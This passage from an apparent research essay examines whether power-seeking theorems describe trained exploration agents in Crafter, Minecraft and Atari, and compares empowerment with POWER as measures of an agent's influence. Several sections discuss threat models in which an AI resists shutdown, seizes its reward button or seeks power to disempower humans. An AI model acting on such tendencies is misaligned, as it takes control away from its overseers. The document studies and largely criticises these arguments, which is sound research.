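New images are also much easier to get in Minecraft than in Crafter, where the camera always looks down on the player and an agent has to go somewhere or change something to get a new view. When Matusch and colleagues measured how varied the screens were in Minecraft, the random agent came first, ahead of RND, which they attribute to random camera movements producing many different images. Burda and colleagues demonstrated an extreme version of this problem in a three-dimensional maze, where an agent that could produce random images itself collected its bonus without making progress.

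In *Unsupervised Skill-Discovery and Skill-Learning in Minecraft*, Nieto, Creus and Giro-i-Nieto (2021) trained agents to develop a set of distinguishable behaviours without reward. With only images as input, the method worked in toy maps but did not scale to realistic ones, so Nieto and colleagues also gave the agents their relative position. The agents learned basic navigation, but this doesn't show whether agents gather items without reward.

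#### Agents that only look reward-free

Much more impressive collecting in Minecraft comes from agents whose training or instructions already favour it.

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) describes an agent with an exploration bonus for obtaining items from a fixed list. At first the bonus distracted the agent from its assigned tasks, because it could earn more by collecting things it already knew how to get. The researchers then stopped rewarding an item once the agent succeeded at obtaining it more than 10% of the time. With this change the agent discovered all the surface and stone items on the list and most of those that involve iron and redstone. But the bonus directly rewards obtaining items, which is enough to explain the agent's interest in them.

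Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to choose its goals and write its programs. Its developers instructed the model to discover as many different things as possible. Unlike an agent with only a novelty bonus, GPT-4 had already learned from text about Minecraft that players start with wood and then make a pickaxe. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to Crafter. Its language model receives an introduction to the game and its rules, then writes a function that proposes and ranks goals. The system also blocks many of the actions that don't fit the current goals. Such agents may gather wood because people have written that players should.

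*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) extracts skills from 500 Minecraft episodes without using skill labels. The episodes come from VPT, a model that OpenAI trained on videos of people playing, and the researchers kept runs in which it had collected two blocks of stone. "Unsupervised" describes how the method divides the recordings into skills, after human players and the researchers' selection had already determined what the agent gathered.

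### Other explanations for the collecting

The best evidence from agents without reward comes from Crafter, where exploring agents collect more wood than random agents and sometimes make tools. Several features of the game could produce this result even if the items had no instrumental value for the agent.

#### A new item is a new sight

The agent's input image includes its inventory, so a bonus for unfamiliar images can reward a new pickaxe before the agent has used it. According to *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), the panel with the inventory and health uses 16 textures, compared with 18 for the map.

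Items can also turn a view the agent has already seen into a new image. An agent can have a wood pickaxe, a wood sword, both or neither, so each view of the landscape comes in four versions. An agent that maximises the entropy of whole images could gain up to 2 bits of entropy by spreading its time evenly over all four.

Comparing swords with pickaxes gives a rough check on this explanation. A pickaxe gives access to stone, and through stone to coal, furnaces and better tools, while a sword helps only in fights. If the exploring agents made tools because of what the tools let them do next, we would expect them to make more pickaxes than swords. In Hafner's benchmark, RND made a wood pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes and a wood sword in 2.6%, and Plan2Explore made each in 3.3%. These nearly equal rates fit an agent that seeks new images, including new inventory icons, or one that stands beside a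 table with some wood and tries every action.

The agents' use of their pickaxes suggests the same conclusion. An agent needs a pickaxe to mine stone, so every episode with stone is also an episode with a pickaxe. RND collected stone in 0.6% of episodes, or about a quarter of those in which it made a pickaxe. For Plan2Explore the share was about 15%. A defender of the instrumental reading can reply that the agents were unskilled and may have died or failed to find any stone, which is quite possible after only a million steps.

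#### Walking past more trees

Random actions unlock several achievements, so only the improvement over random play needs an explanation. But random play is a weak comparison for an agent that tends to keep moving in the same direction. After 100 random moves in four directions on an open plain, an agent is typically only about 10 cells from where it started, while 100 moves in a straight line could take it across the whole 64-by-64 map.

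The second agent will pass many more trees and lakes. If it also presses the interact button occasionally, it will collect more wood and drink more water without any interest in either. This happens easily in Crafter because the same button is used for chopping, drinking, mining and fighting, and a crafting action has no effect if the agent lacks the materials. The Crafter studies above compare their explorers with agents that choose a new random action at each step, but don't include an agent that merely walks further.

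This explanation works better for water and wood than for tools. An agent needs a table nearby and wood left over to make a pickaxe, and the exploring agents made pickaxes roughly ten times as often as the random agent. Still, an agent that finds more wood will place more tables by chance, which gives it more chances to press the pickaxe button beside one.

#### The game rewards curiosity by design

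Lidayan and colleagues note that Crafter's achievements mark all the meaningful changes a player can make. An agent that tries to make new things happen must therefore unlock achievements, many of which consist of collecting or making something. The order of the achievements also helps the agent, because each discovery along the technology tree makes the next one possible.

Matusch and colleagues use the term "coincidental task reward" for a score that an agent earns without aiming for it. They think it works as a measure of exploration in a game like Super Mario Bros., where there is one way forward, but may fail where many different tasks are possible. Crafter lies in between because its world is open but its technology tree has a definite direction.

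Defenders of the theorems could accept all this and argue that it supports them. Crafter's designer made materials useful for many later steps, so an agent that explores those steps has to gather materials, which is what instrumental value means. But picking up wood in Crafter changes the image the agent sees, unlocks an achievement and opens up new options all at once. Separating these explanations would require items that look new but are useless, or useful items that don't look new.

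#### Using a resource and keeping it

The success rates count each achievement only once per episode, so they would not show that the agents accumulated wood, even if the agents collected it for what it made possible.

Counting every log an agent collects would help only partly, because materials in Crafter are meant to be used. An agent that collects ten logs and turns them into tables and tools may end up with fewer logs in its inventory than one that collects three and keeps them. Hafner plots how often the agents unlocked each achievement during training, but these counts don't subtract what an agent has used, and the benchmark's results don't include the game's exact inventory counts.

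## Whether the observed behaviour confirms the theorems

Experiments can test whether the power-seeking theorems describe trained agents, and so whether we can use them to predict what such agents will do. They can't confirm or refute the theorems themselves, because the proofs of Turner and colleagues hold whether an agent avoids every pit or jumps into every one.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad explains why this claim needs its own support. He splits Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis into the claim that certain means would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve and the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow makes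 a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Becoming a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but it would take more time than the money is worth to him.

Experiments on exploring agents show what those agents pursue, but much less about whether surviving or collecting would help with other goals, since each agent has only its exploration bonus.

### The argument and its premises

To get from the agents' behaviour to the conclusion that the theorems describe them, one needs five premises:

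1. In games like these, most reward functions favour staying alive and keeping options open.
2. The exploration bonus is a fair sample of those reward functions.
3. Training either comes close enough to an optimal policy or is retargetable, so that a different reward would lead to correspondingly different behaviour.
4. The agents do survive and collect things.
5. They would be less likely to do so if the theorems did not describe them.

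The premise that the agents survive and collect things is fairly well supported for survival, at least in Super Mario Bros. and some Atari games, but less so for collecting. Exploring agents in Crafter gathered wood in about twice as many episodes as random agents did, but the studies don't show that these agents built up a stock. The other premises are harder to defend.

### Do most reward functions favour survival and items?

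The theorems about survival concern terminal states, but the games in the curiosity study restarted after death. Someone who wants to keep the premise therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on the exact form of Turner and colleagues' proofs.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A dead agent can do nothing, so it has only one lottery. A living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can usually get others. Whatever the agent wants, the best lottery in the larger set is at least as good as the one it would get by dying. If we know nothing about its goals, we should therefore expect it to choose survival more often than not.

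In Tarsney's argument for survival, the larger set of options contains the smaller one, so the argument doesn't require a copy of one set inside the other. But it does require that a dead agent has no further choices. An agent whose game restarts can choose again a moment later, so the argument fails in the same games as the theorems do.

Tarsney considers the case for resources more tenuous than the case for survival. Money, energy or computing power would expand an agent's set of lotteries in every direction if they made it better at achieving any end at all, but he calls this assumption quite idealised. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Making an iron pickaxe in Crafter, for example, uses up materials the agent could have used for other things.

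Thorstad uses the term "premise shifting" for a common mistake in arguing that advanced AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He points out that the theorems support a different claim, that an agent would resist being shut down. Such resistance might explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent with dangerous goals, but it doesn't show that the agent would have such goals. Someone who cites agents collecting wood in Crafter as confirmation of theorems about terminal states makes a similar shift. Collecting wood could at most support Turner and colleagues' unproved conjecture about resources, and dodging enemies in an Atari game doesn't support even that.

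#### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that the count of reward functions depends too heavily on how one models shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep.

Suppose an agent must choose between a garden with two states and a Dreamland with 98, and can stay forever in any of them. If the states' rewards are independent draws from the same distribution and γ is close to 1, the best state is in Dreamland for 98% of reward functions. The theorems were supposed to show that agents avoid Dreamland, but here they would imply that optimal agents usually choose it.

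Defenders can accept this result, but Thorstad replies that designers could then easily fix the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. They can instead object that a sophisticated agent would see the states of Dreamland as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this objection, but it abandons the method of counting states. The thousands of patterns open to a living Pac-Man might also be much the same to a particular agent.

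A programmer could build something like Dreamland into an Atari game by adding 98 game-over screens that the player can wander through. An agent with a novelty bonus might well die to see them, then stop seeking them once they were familiar. To predict this, we would need to know how different the screens look to the agent and how quickly its bonus wears off. Knowing how many reward functions favour dying would not help.

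### One bonus is a poor sample

Turner and colleagues' theorems compare all the rearrangements of a reward function. An experiment with one exploration bonus covers at most one of those rearrangements, and strictly speaking not even one, because the bonus changes during training. If an agent with this bonus survives, we still don't know what agents with the other rearrangements would do.

Trying several exploration bonuses does less to confirm the theorems than it might seem to, because researchers design and select bonuses to explore well. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 possible bonuses lead an agent to avoid death. Researchers try them all in a game where the agent has to stay alive to see new rooms, and publish the ten that reach the most rooms. All ten published agents will avoid death, although 90% of the possible bonuses don't lead an agent to do so.

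Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related criticism, which he calls designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose the reward function, so they show what might happen if designers used no judgment. We want to know what is likely given the choices designers actually make. We know a good deal about those choices for exploration bonuses. Designers want an agent that keeps finding new things, and in many games an agent that dies has to replay the opening before it can find anything new.

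#### What a rearrangement can tell us about an agent

In his later paper, Thorstad adds that facts about rearranged rewards are "motivationally inert", meaning that we can learn little from them about how any particular agent will behave. He returns to Turner and colleagues' example in which an agent can shut down or enter a left or right room. Suppose it values shutdown at 3, the two further states of the left room at 2 each, those of the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent will shut itself down. It would go right if we swapped the value of shutdown with that of a state in the right room, but that doesn't affect what it does now, because it acts on the values it has.

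If only the long-run average matters, shutdown is the single best choice for about 19% of the rearrangements of these eight values. That figure would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of shutdown if the values had been assigned at random, but not for the original agent, which will certainly choose shutdown.

A defender could reply that the count describes how easily the agent might have turned out differently. Thorstad answers with his own values, under which helping an old lady across the street is worth 1 and robbing her is worth −100. Swapping these values is a rearrangement that would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Nor would adding blackmail and murder to the list make him more likely to commit a crime, although it would greatly increase the share of rearrangements under which he would prefer a crime. His values come from learning and upbringing,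 which make some rearrangements more likely than others.

Counting rearrangements makes most sense when we know nothing about an agent's goal. With an exploring agent, we know the formula for its bonus, and we can often work out directly whether dying would reduce it. Dying sends Burda and colleagues' agents back to familiar screens, and once we know this, counting rearrangements adds little to the prediction.

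The count could still be useful for agents whose goals we don't know, but then it matters which goals training tends to produce. Gallow concludes that armchair reasoning can't settle this and calls for more careful empirical work on the desires that future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

### From optimal policies to trained networks

The premise about training can be true in either of two ways, and exploring agents give little direct evidence for either.

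Mathematicians have proved that some simple algorithms converge to an optimal policy. One is value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates it. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, an algorithm that converges on a power-seeking rule will show the same tendencies after a long but finite run. The curious agents in Atari games use neural networks instead of tables. These networks have to generalise from the screens they have seen to others, and the convergence proofs for tables don't apply to them.

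Theorems based on retargetability don't assume optimal behaviour, but one can't observe retargetability in a single agent. Turner and Tadepalli stress that it is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. Testing for retargetability therefore means changing the reward and training again. They imagine an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that receives a reward of 1 in its starting position and nothing elsewhere. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If one then moves the reward to the end of the game, only an algorithm that explores very well will learn to go there.

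Studies of exploration compare different bonuses, but replacing prediction error with state entropy doesn't move fixed rewards between states. The studies therefore show that agents can learn to reach distant parts of a game, which is necessary for retargetability there, but not that the agents would go wherever the rewards were moved.

#### Turner's later view

Alexander Turner, who led the work on both sets of theorems, has since come to doubt that reward functions describe what trained agents want. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not in general produce agents that try to get reward. Reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to it. An AI able to seize its reward button wouldn't necessarily do so, because training may never have strengthened computations that lead to seizing it. He adds that if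 reward always became the learner's goal, a learning algorithm could force a person to become a drug addict.

Turner still thinks his theorems are correct, but he now considers optimal policies a misleading model of trained networks. He thinks the theorems are relevant to agents that represent goals internally and use those goals to choose plans, rather than to whatever behaviour a reward function produces.

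This makes the exploring agents harder to interpret. A network trained on a novelty bonus may dodge skulls because it predicts new screens beyond them, or because training has made it tend to jump when a skull comes near. Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent could get some way through an unfamiliar level without further training, which would fit either explanation. Plan2Explore comes closer to the kind of agent Turner now has in mind, since it trains on imagined sequences of events, but it doesn't compare plans while it plays.

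Defenders can point out that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to learn that dying reduces its reward. If people can see at a glance that a player shouldn't walk into a ghost, a reasonably capable agent can learn it too. This is a good reason to expect survival in many games, but it applies to any competent agent whose reward stops or shrinks after death, and it doesn't rely on counting reward functions.

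Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume agents are clever enough to disempower humanity but simple enough for a basic model of reinforcement learning to describe. This is a weak reason not to apply the theorems to agents that play Atari games, because these are fairly simple reinforcement learners. But it makes it harder to extend the evidence from them to agents that reason about their goals.

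### Similar behaviour under different bonuses

The best argument that the observed behaviour confirms the theorems is that agents survive under a variety of bonuses. Agents that seek prediction error and agents that seek varied futures have both learned to avoid death in some environments. Berseth and colleagues' agents have too, although they seek familiar screens, which is roughly the opposite of seeking novelty.

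The details of each bonus can explain its result, but a defender will reply that it would be a strange coincidence if every bonus favoured survival for a separate reason. The defender can explain all the results by saying that staying alive is useful for almost anything an agent might want to do in these environments. Bostrom's thesis predicts this kind of agreement between agents with different goals.

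Comparing the bonuses within the same game makes the agreement less impressive. In Tetris and Doom, agents that sought familiarity got better at surviving, while agents that sought novelty got worse. The studies mostly show that each bonus can lead to survival in some games. The agents that sought familiarity also needed a special set-up to stop them from ending their games early.

People also designed most of the environments as games, and game designers usually make death a setback that interrupts whatever the player was doing. Survival is therefore useful for many purposes in these games, for reasons that don't depend on the theorems. This supports the informal idea of instrumental convergence, within the range of games that people like to play. It gives much less support to the claim that trained agents follow the majority of an orbit, because none of these experiments varied the reward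 in the way that the theorems do.

### How much the evidence should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. Let T be the hypothesis that the theorems describe trained agents, and R the rival hypothesis that the bonus and the design of the game explain their behaviour without the theorems. If these are the only two possibilities, then

P(T | survival) = P(survival | T) · P(T) / [P(survival | T) · P(T) + P(survival | R) · P(R)]

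The table uses invented likelihoods and starts from an even prior, a probability of 50% for each hypothesis.

| Chance of survival if T is true | Chance of survival if R is true | Probability of T after survival | Probability of T after a failure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |

In the first row, survival is very likely under T but almost as likely under R, so observing it is only weak evidence for T. In the second row, survival is slightly less likely under T, but observing it is much stronger evidence because survival is unlikely under R.

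The existing experiments on survival are closer to the first row. Burda and colleagues can explain why their agents avoid death by the fact that dying returns them to a familiar starting point, so survival was to be expected even if the theorems don't apply. Collecting wood in Crafter also has other possible explanations, since a wandering agent passes more trees and a new item changes what the agent sees.

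Observing many games helps only if they provide independent evidence. With likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8, ten independent observations of survival would raise a 50% prior to 76%. But if the familiar restart explains survival in one Atari game, it probably explains it in the others too, so ten games would provide little more evidence than one.

The same calculation shows why a fair sample of reward functions would be much stronger evidence. Suppose survival offers four copies of the options that death offers. Turner and Tadepalli's result then implies that at least four reward functions favour survival for every one that favours death. If the theorems describe trained agents, about 80% of agents with randomly rearranged rewards should survive. Suppose the rival hypothesis predicts 50%. One surviving agent would raise the probability that the theorems describe trained agents from 50% to 62%. If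 nine of ten such agents survived, it would rise to 96%, and if only five survived, it would fall to 10%.

The 80% in this example comes from the four copies. Turner and colleagues' original results would allow an even split, so without a count of copies, those results don't imply that survival should be common.

### How strong a prediction to expect

A likelihood of 0.9 assumes that the theorems, if they describe trained agents, strongly predict survival. Gallow and Tarsney give reasons to doubt this.

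Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with randomly chosen desires. He asks whether she is more likely to choose a given act than she would be if all the available acts were equally likely. This is a modest standard, because an act can meet it and still be very unlikely. A person picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

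Gallow does find a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In one example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance that she will wait on the first day. So the bias can be large, even though she is as likely to prefer the first prize to the fifth as the fifth to the first.

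But a bias towards further choices can make an agent less likely to survive. In Gallow's next example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If there are at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans, since she can stop before any of the rounds or play them all. If she is equally likely to adopt each plan, she has a 10/11 (about 91%) chance of playing the first round and only about a 47% chance of surviving the game, whereas taking the safe option at the start would have kept her alive for certain.

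Exploring agents may face choices of this kind. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent has to risk its life to reach new rooms. If it died often, that could reflect a preference for more options.

Tarsney shows that the direction of the prediction can even depend on the kind of goals agents have. In a version of his example with ten possible outcomes, the first path lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An easily pleased agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, so it expects 1 from the first path and 11/12 from the second. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it expects 1/9 from the first path and 1/4 from the second.

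Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of both kinds of agent. An exploring agent may even change from one kind to the other during training. Early on, nearly every screen is new, so almost any outcome brings a bonus, but later only a few unfamiliar places do.

If we lowered the likelihood of survival under T from 0.9 to 0.6 because of these doubts, and kept it at 0.8 under the rival explanation, survival would count slightly against the theorems. A prior of 50% for T would fall to 43%.

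### What would count against the theorems

If survival counts in favour of T, some failures to survive must count against it. In the first row of the table, a failure lowers the probability of T by 17 percentage points, while a success raises it by only 3. But defenders can explain away most failures in one of three ways.

An agent may fail to show a behaviour because it lacks the skill. Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent never got past one difficult pit, so we can't tell whether it would have preferred the other side. We also can't infer the preferences of the Minecraft agents from their failure to gather wood, because they failed even when rewarded for it. A failure is informative only if an agent of the same kind can learn the behaviour when rewarded for it.

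The games used often don't meet the theorems' conditions, for example because they restart after death. An agent's behaviour in such a game is not evidence for or against the theorems.

Defenders of the theorems can also say that the novelty bonus is one of the minority of reward functions that favour death. The theorems allow for such functions, so the humanoid that jumped off a cliff in search of novelty doesn't contradict them. Only failures across many reward functions would, provided that nobody had selected those functions for their effect on survival.

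In Crafter, exploring agents collected saplings less often than random agents did, which is harder to blame on a lack of skill. The exploring agents may not have learned that a sapling eventually provides food, in which case they had no reason to value it as a resource. The result also counts only against the conjecture about resources, not the theorems.

Each of these excuses also weakens the support that the defender can draw from survival. If trained agents often lack the skill to survive, or often have bonuses that belong to the minority, then survival was less likely under T than assumed. If its likelihood under T fell from 0.9 to 0.8, it would equal the likelihood under the rival, and neither survival nor death would be evidence for or against the theorems.

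## Ways to measure an agent's power over its environment

If survival and collecting have too many other explanations, one can instead measure how much power an agent has in each state it visits and check whether that power grows. The main candidate measures are the number of states the agent can reach, its empowerment, and POWER, which is the best value it could obtain, averaged over many reward functions.

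### Three measures of a two-button game

The simplest method is to count the states the agent could be in after a chosen number of steps. This count doesn't measure how reliably the agent can reach each state.

Empowerment includes reliability. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is a quantity from information theory, the most information that a sender could get through a noisy line. Here the sender chooses actions, and the receiver sees only the state that results:

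empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′) = max [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ]

H(S′) is the receiver's uncertainty about the next state, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that would remain if the receiver knew the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. The maximizing distribution is used only in the calculation, and the agent may never follow it, because empowerment measures what the agent could do.

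Suppose an agent presses a left or right button to enter the left or right room, where it stays forever. Each room's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

| What the buttons do | Reachable rooms | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads to its own room | 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Each leads to its own room 90% of the time, otherwise to the other | 2 | 0.53 bits | 0.633 |
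| Left always works, right leads to either room at random | 2 | 0.32 bits | 0.583 |
| Both lead to either room at random | 2 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Both lead to the left room | 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 |

When the buttons work 90% of the time and a sender uses both equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the room. Knowing which button was pressed reduces this to 0.47 bits, a difference of 0.53 bits. For POWER, the agent gets the better room 90% of the time and the worse one otherwise, which gives 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.633.

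The first four rows have the same room count, although the agent has full control in one and none in another. Empowerment and POWER give the same order, but the 10% error rate removes almost half of the empowerment that control adds and only a fifth of the POWER. Empowerment falls more because it measures how much information the agent's actions carry about where it ends up, and occasional errors remove much of that information even though an agent that wants the better room still usually gets it.

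### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

In a deterministic game, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after the chosen number of steps. Turner and colleagues use this formula in an appendix to construct cases where empowerment seems to give the wrong answer.

Empowerment can depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Suppose an agent in a hub can enter either of two rooms, and each room leads straight back to the hub. The agent's empowerment at the hub is 1 bit for one step and 0 for two, and it keeps alternating as the number of steps grows. POWER weights all future steps by the discount rate γ. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], POWER at the hub approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

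Empowerment and POWER can also differ when the agent's path matters. Suppose an agent passes through a left or right gate and then settles in a left or right room. In one building, each gate leads only to the room on its own side. In a second, each gate leads to both rooms. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon, because there are always two places the agent could be. But if the left gate and the right room carry rewards, the agent can collect both only in the second building. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, its POWER is about 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second.

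Turner and colleagues mention counting whole sequences of states instead of final states as a possible repair. The first building then scores 1 bit and the second 2 bits. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use this kind of empowerment and show how much it can differ from the ability to achieve goals. In their example, a robot decides which controls work for a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can activate a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. The person can then flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. If the robot instead lets the person go straight to any goal, there are only 13 sequences, or 3.7 bits, so the person's empowerment is higher with the useless board.

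The disagreement is smaller in environments not designed to produce it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities. They compared empowerment with the sum of an agent's chances of bringing about each of the five outcomes when it tries to. This sum ranks states as POWER would if one randomly chosen outcome gave a reward of 1 forever and the others gave none. The rank correlation was 0.58, which implies that the two measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. The test favoured agreement because every outcome was a possible goal and there were no useless switches.

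#### A guarantee that does not rank states

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that empowerment guarantees some ability to earn reward. They give an agent a set of skills, which are ready-made policies, and let it choose the best one after it learns the reward function. Each state's reward is drawn from the same bell curve, centred on zero with a variance equal to the number of states. The agent's average reward is then at least about half the information, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), that its choice of skill carries about its later state.

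This is only a lower bound, so a state with more empowerment can be worse for earning reward. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with one state that leads reliably to two places and another that leads less reliably to three. Suppose the first state lets the agent reach either of two rooms with certainty, while the second lets it aim for any of three rooms, with an 85% chance of reaching the one it wants and a 7.5% chance of ending up in each of the others. Under uniform rewards, the first state has 1 bit of empowerment and a POWER of 0.667, while the second has 0.83 bits and a POWER of 0.694.

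The proof also requires rewards that treat all states alike. If rewards vary only among states the agent can't influence, its empowerment can be arbitrarily large while its ability to earn reward stays close to zero.

### Estimating POWER in a game

These examples have known rules. To estimate POWER in an unfamiliar game, one could combine exploration with planning:

1. Let an agent explore without reward, and record what each action led to.
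2. Estimate the transition probabilities from the record.
3. Draw many reward functions from a chosen distribution.
4. For each one, find the best policy in the estimated model and its value from state s, leaving out the reward of s itself.
5. Average these values and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ.

Drawing a limited number of reward functions adds little error. In the two-button game with reliable buttons, 1,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.007. Errors in the estimated model are a more serious problem.

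Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, show how to keep them small in environments with few states. Their algorithm takes each state and time step in turn, sets up an artificial reward for being there at that moment, and learns policies that get there. It then runs a random mixture of these policies to collect data. For a small permitted error ε, the number of episodes it needs is at most proportional to

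H⁵ · S² · A / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. With high probability, the estimated value of every policy under every reward function is then within ε of its true value. An average over reward functions is at least as accurate, so the method gives a sound estimate of POWER at the start of the game, in a version that counts reward over a fixed number of steps.

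For a single reward function known in advance, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the number of states, S. But Jin and colleagues prove that for any method that covers all reward functions, the number must grow at least in proportion to S².

Jin and colleagues' guarantee concerns values from the start of an episode. States that every policy is extremely unlikely to reach barely affect those values, so Jin and colleagues can ignore them. This is a drawback when comparing the POWER of different states. If a player has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a hidden vault, the data will probably contain nothing about the vault, however many options it offers.

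#### Maps of POWER in gridworlds

When the environment's rules are known, one can map POWER directly, without exploration. Experimenters have done this for gridworlds in which an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. They drew each cell's reward uniformly between 0 and 1 and used value iteration to find the optimal values.

In a three-by-three grid, the centre cell had the most POWER. In a maze, the result depended on the discount rate, γ. At γ = 0.01, POWER was high at every junction, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Almost only the next step's reward counts at this rate, so POWER is close to n/(n + 1), where n is the number of cells the agent could be in next, including its current one. This gives about 4/5 at a three-way junction, 3/4 in a corridor and 2/3 at a dead end. At γ = 0.99, POWER was highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze, from which no other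 cell was far away. The same shift appeared in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

The maps for far-sighted agents make small differences in power look large, because each map's colours run from its lowest value to its highest. An agent in these grids can always step back, so the limit that Turner and colleagues prove for reversible moves applies, and at γ = 0.99 neighbouring cells differ in power by at most 0.01.

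The maps also show how much POWER each cell has, but they don't show that agents seek out the cells with high POWER. An agent with a particular reward function goes to the cell with the highest reward and stays there, even if that cell is a dead end. Its POWER may rise as it passes through junctions and fall as it reaches its goal. A test for power-seeking would therefore have to measure POWER along the agent's whole path.

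### How the choice of reward functions changes the answer

Anyone who estimates POWER has to choose a distribution of reward functions. In the two-button game with uniformly distributed rewards, the agent has more POWER when both buttons work 90% of the time than when only the left one is reliable. If the left room always gives a reward of 1 and the right room gives 0, the agent's POWER is instead lower in the first case, 0.9 compared with 1.

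*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* avoids this choice by comparing lotteries, but it leaves the two cases unranked because neither offers all the lotteries the other does. With the 90% buttons, the agent can give the left room any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. With the reliable left button, that probability can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

The choice matters even more for resources. Suppose an agent holds five logs and can't get more. The table compares its POWER with that of an agent with no logs, under three assumptions about rewards. In the last column, the agent can burn any number of logs in one step.

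| Reward per step | No logs | Five logs, must keep them | Five logs, can burn them |
|---|---|---|---|
| w for each log, w uniform from 0 to 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| w for each log, w uniform from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| An independent uniform reward for each number of logs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the logs add POWER because every reward function in the sample makes them valuable. Using such rewards to show that resources bring power would be circular. In the other two rows, the logs add POWER only if the agent can get rid of them.

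How one divides the world into states has a similar effect. If a cupboard counts as one state and a field as 99, and every state has its own random reward, a far-sighted agent has a POWER of 0.5 in the cupboard and close to 0.99 in the field. If the reward instead depends only on whether the agent is in the cupboard or the field, its POWER is 0.5 in both.

### Images and long horizons

The guarantee of Jin and colleagues is of little use for a game like Crafter. Crafter's map alone has 4,096 positions, so S² is about 17 million before counting inventories, creatures or episode length. *Offline Multitask Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists later work that extends reward-free exploration to environments with linear or low-rank structure, where fewer numbers can describe the transitions. In the low-rank case, the algorithm must learn a suitable representation while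 it explores.

When the agent's observations are images, counting transitions no longer works and a learned model is needed instead. The model's errors accumulate over long horizons. If it predicts each step correctly with 99% probability, independently of the others, it gets a whole sequence of 100 steps right 37% of the time.

Random rewards also become a problem, because if every possible image has its own independent reward, a network that has learned the value of one screen can't infer the value of a similar one. Smoother reward functions would help, but then the researcher has to decide which features of the screen matter. Ji and colleagues show that empowerment has a different problem. With continuous states, an agent can have unlimited empowerment inside a tiny region because it can choose among ever more finely distinguishable positions, even though a smooth reward function would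 give almost the same reward at all of them.

A planner also can't find the optimal policy in such games, so any estimate is closer to Turner and colleagues' second version of POWER, which uses the best policies the agent knows. In their example with two rare actions and uniform rewards, this version is 1/2 when the agent acts at random, 3/4 once it can choose among three endings, and 5/6 once it can choose among all five. The agent gains this power entirely by learning, since the environment and the agent's place in it stay the same.

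#### Estimating influence from an agent's behaviour

Ji and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, the influence an agent could have, from effective empowerment, the influence it exerts under its current policy. A hiker at the top of a mountain has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down. The hiker's effective empowerment is how much their choices among those trails determine where they end up.

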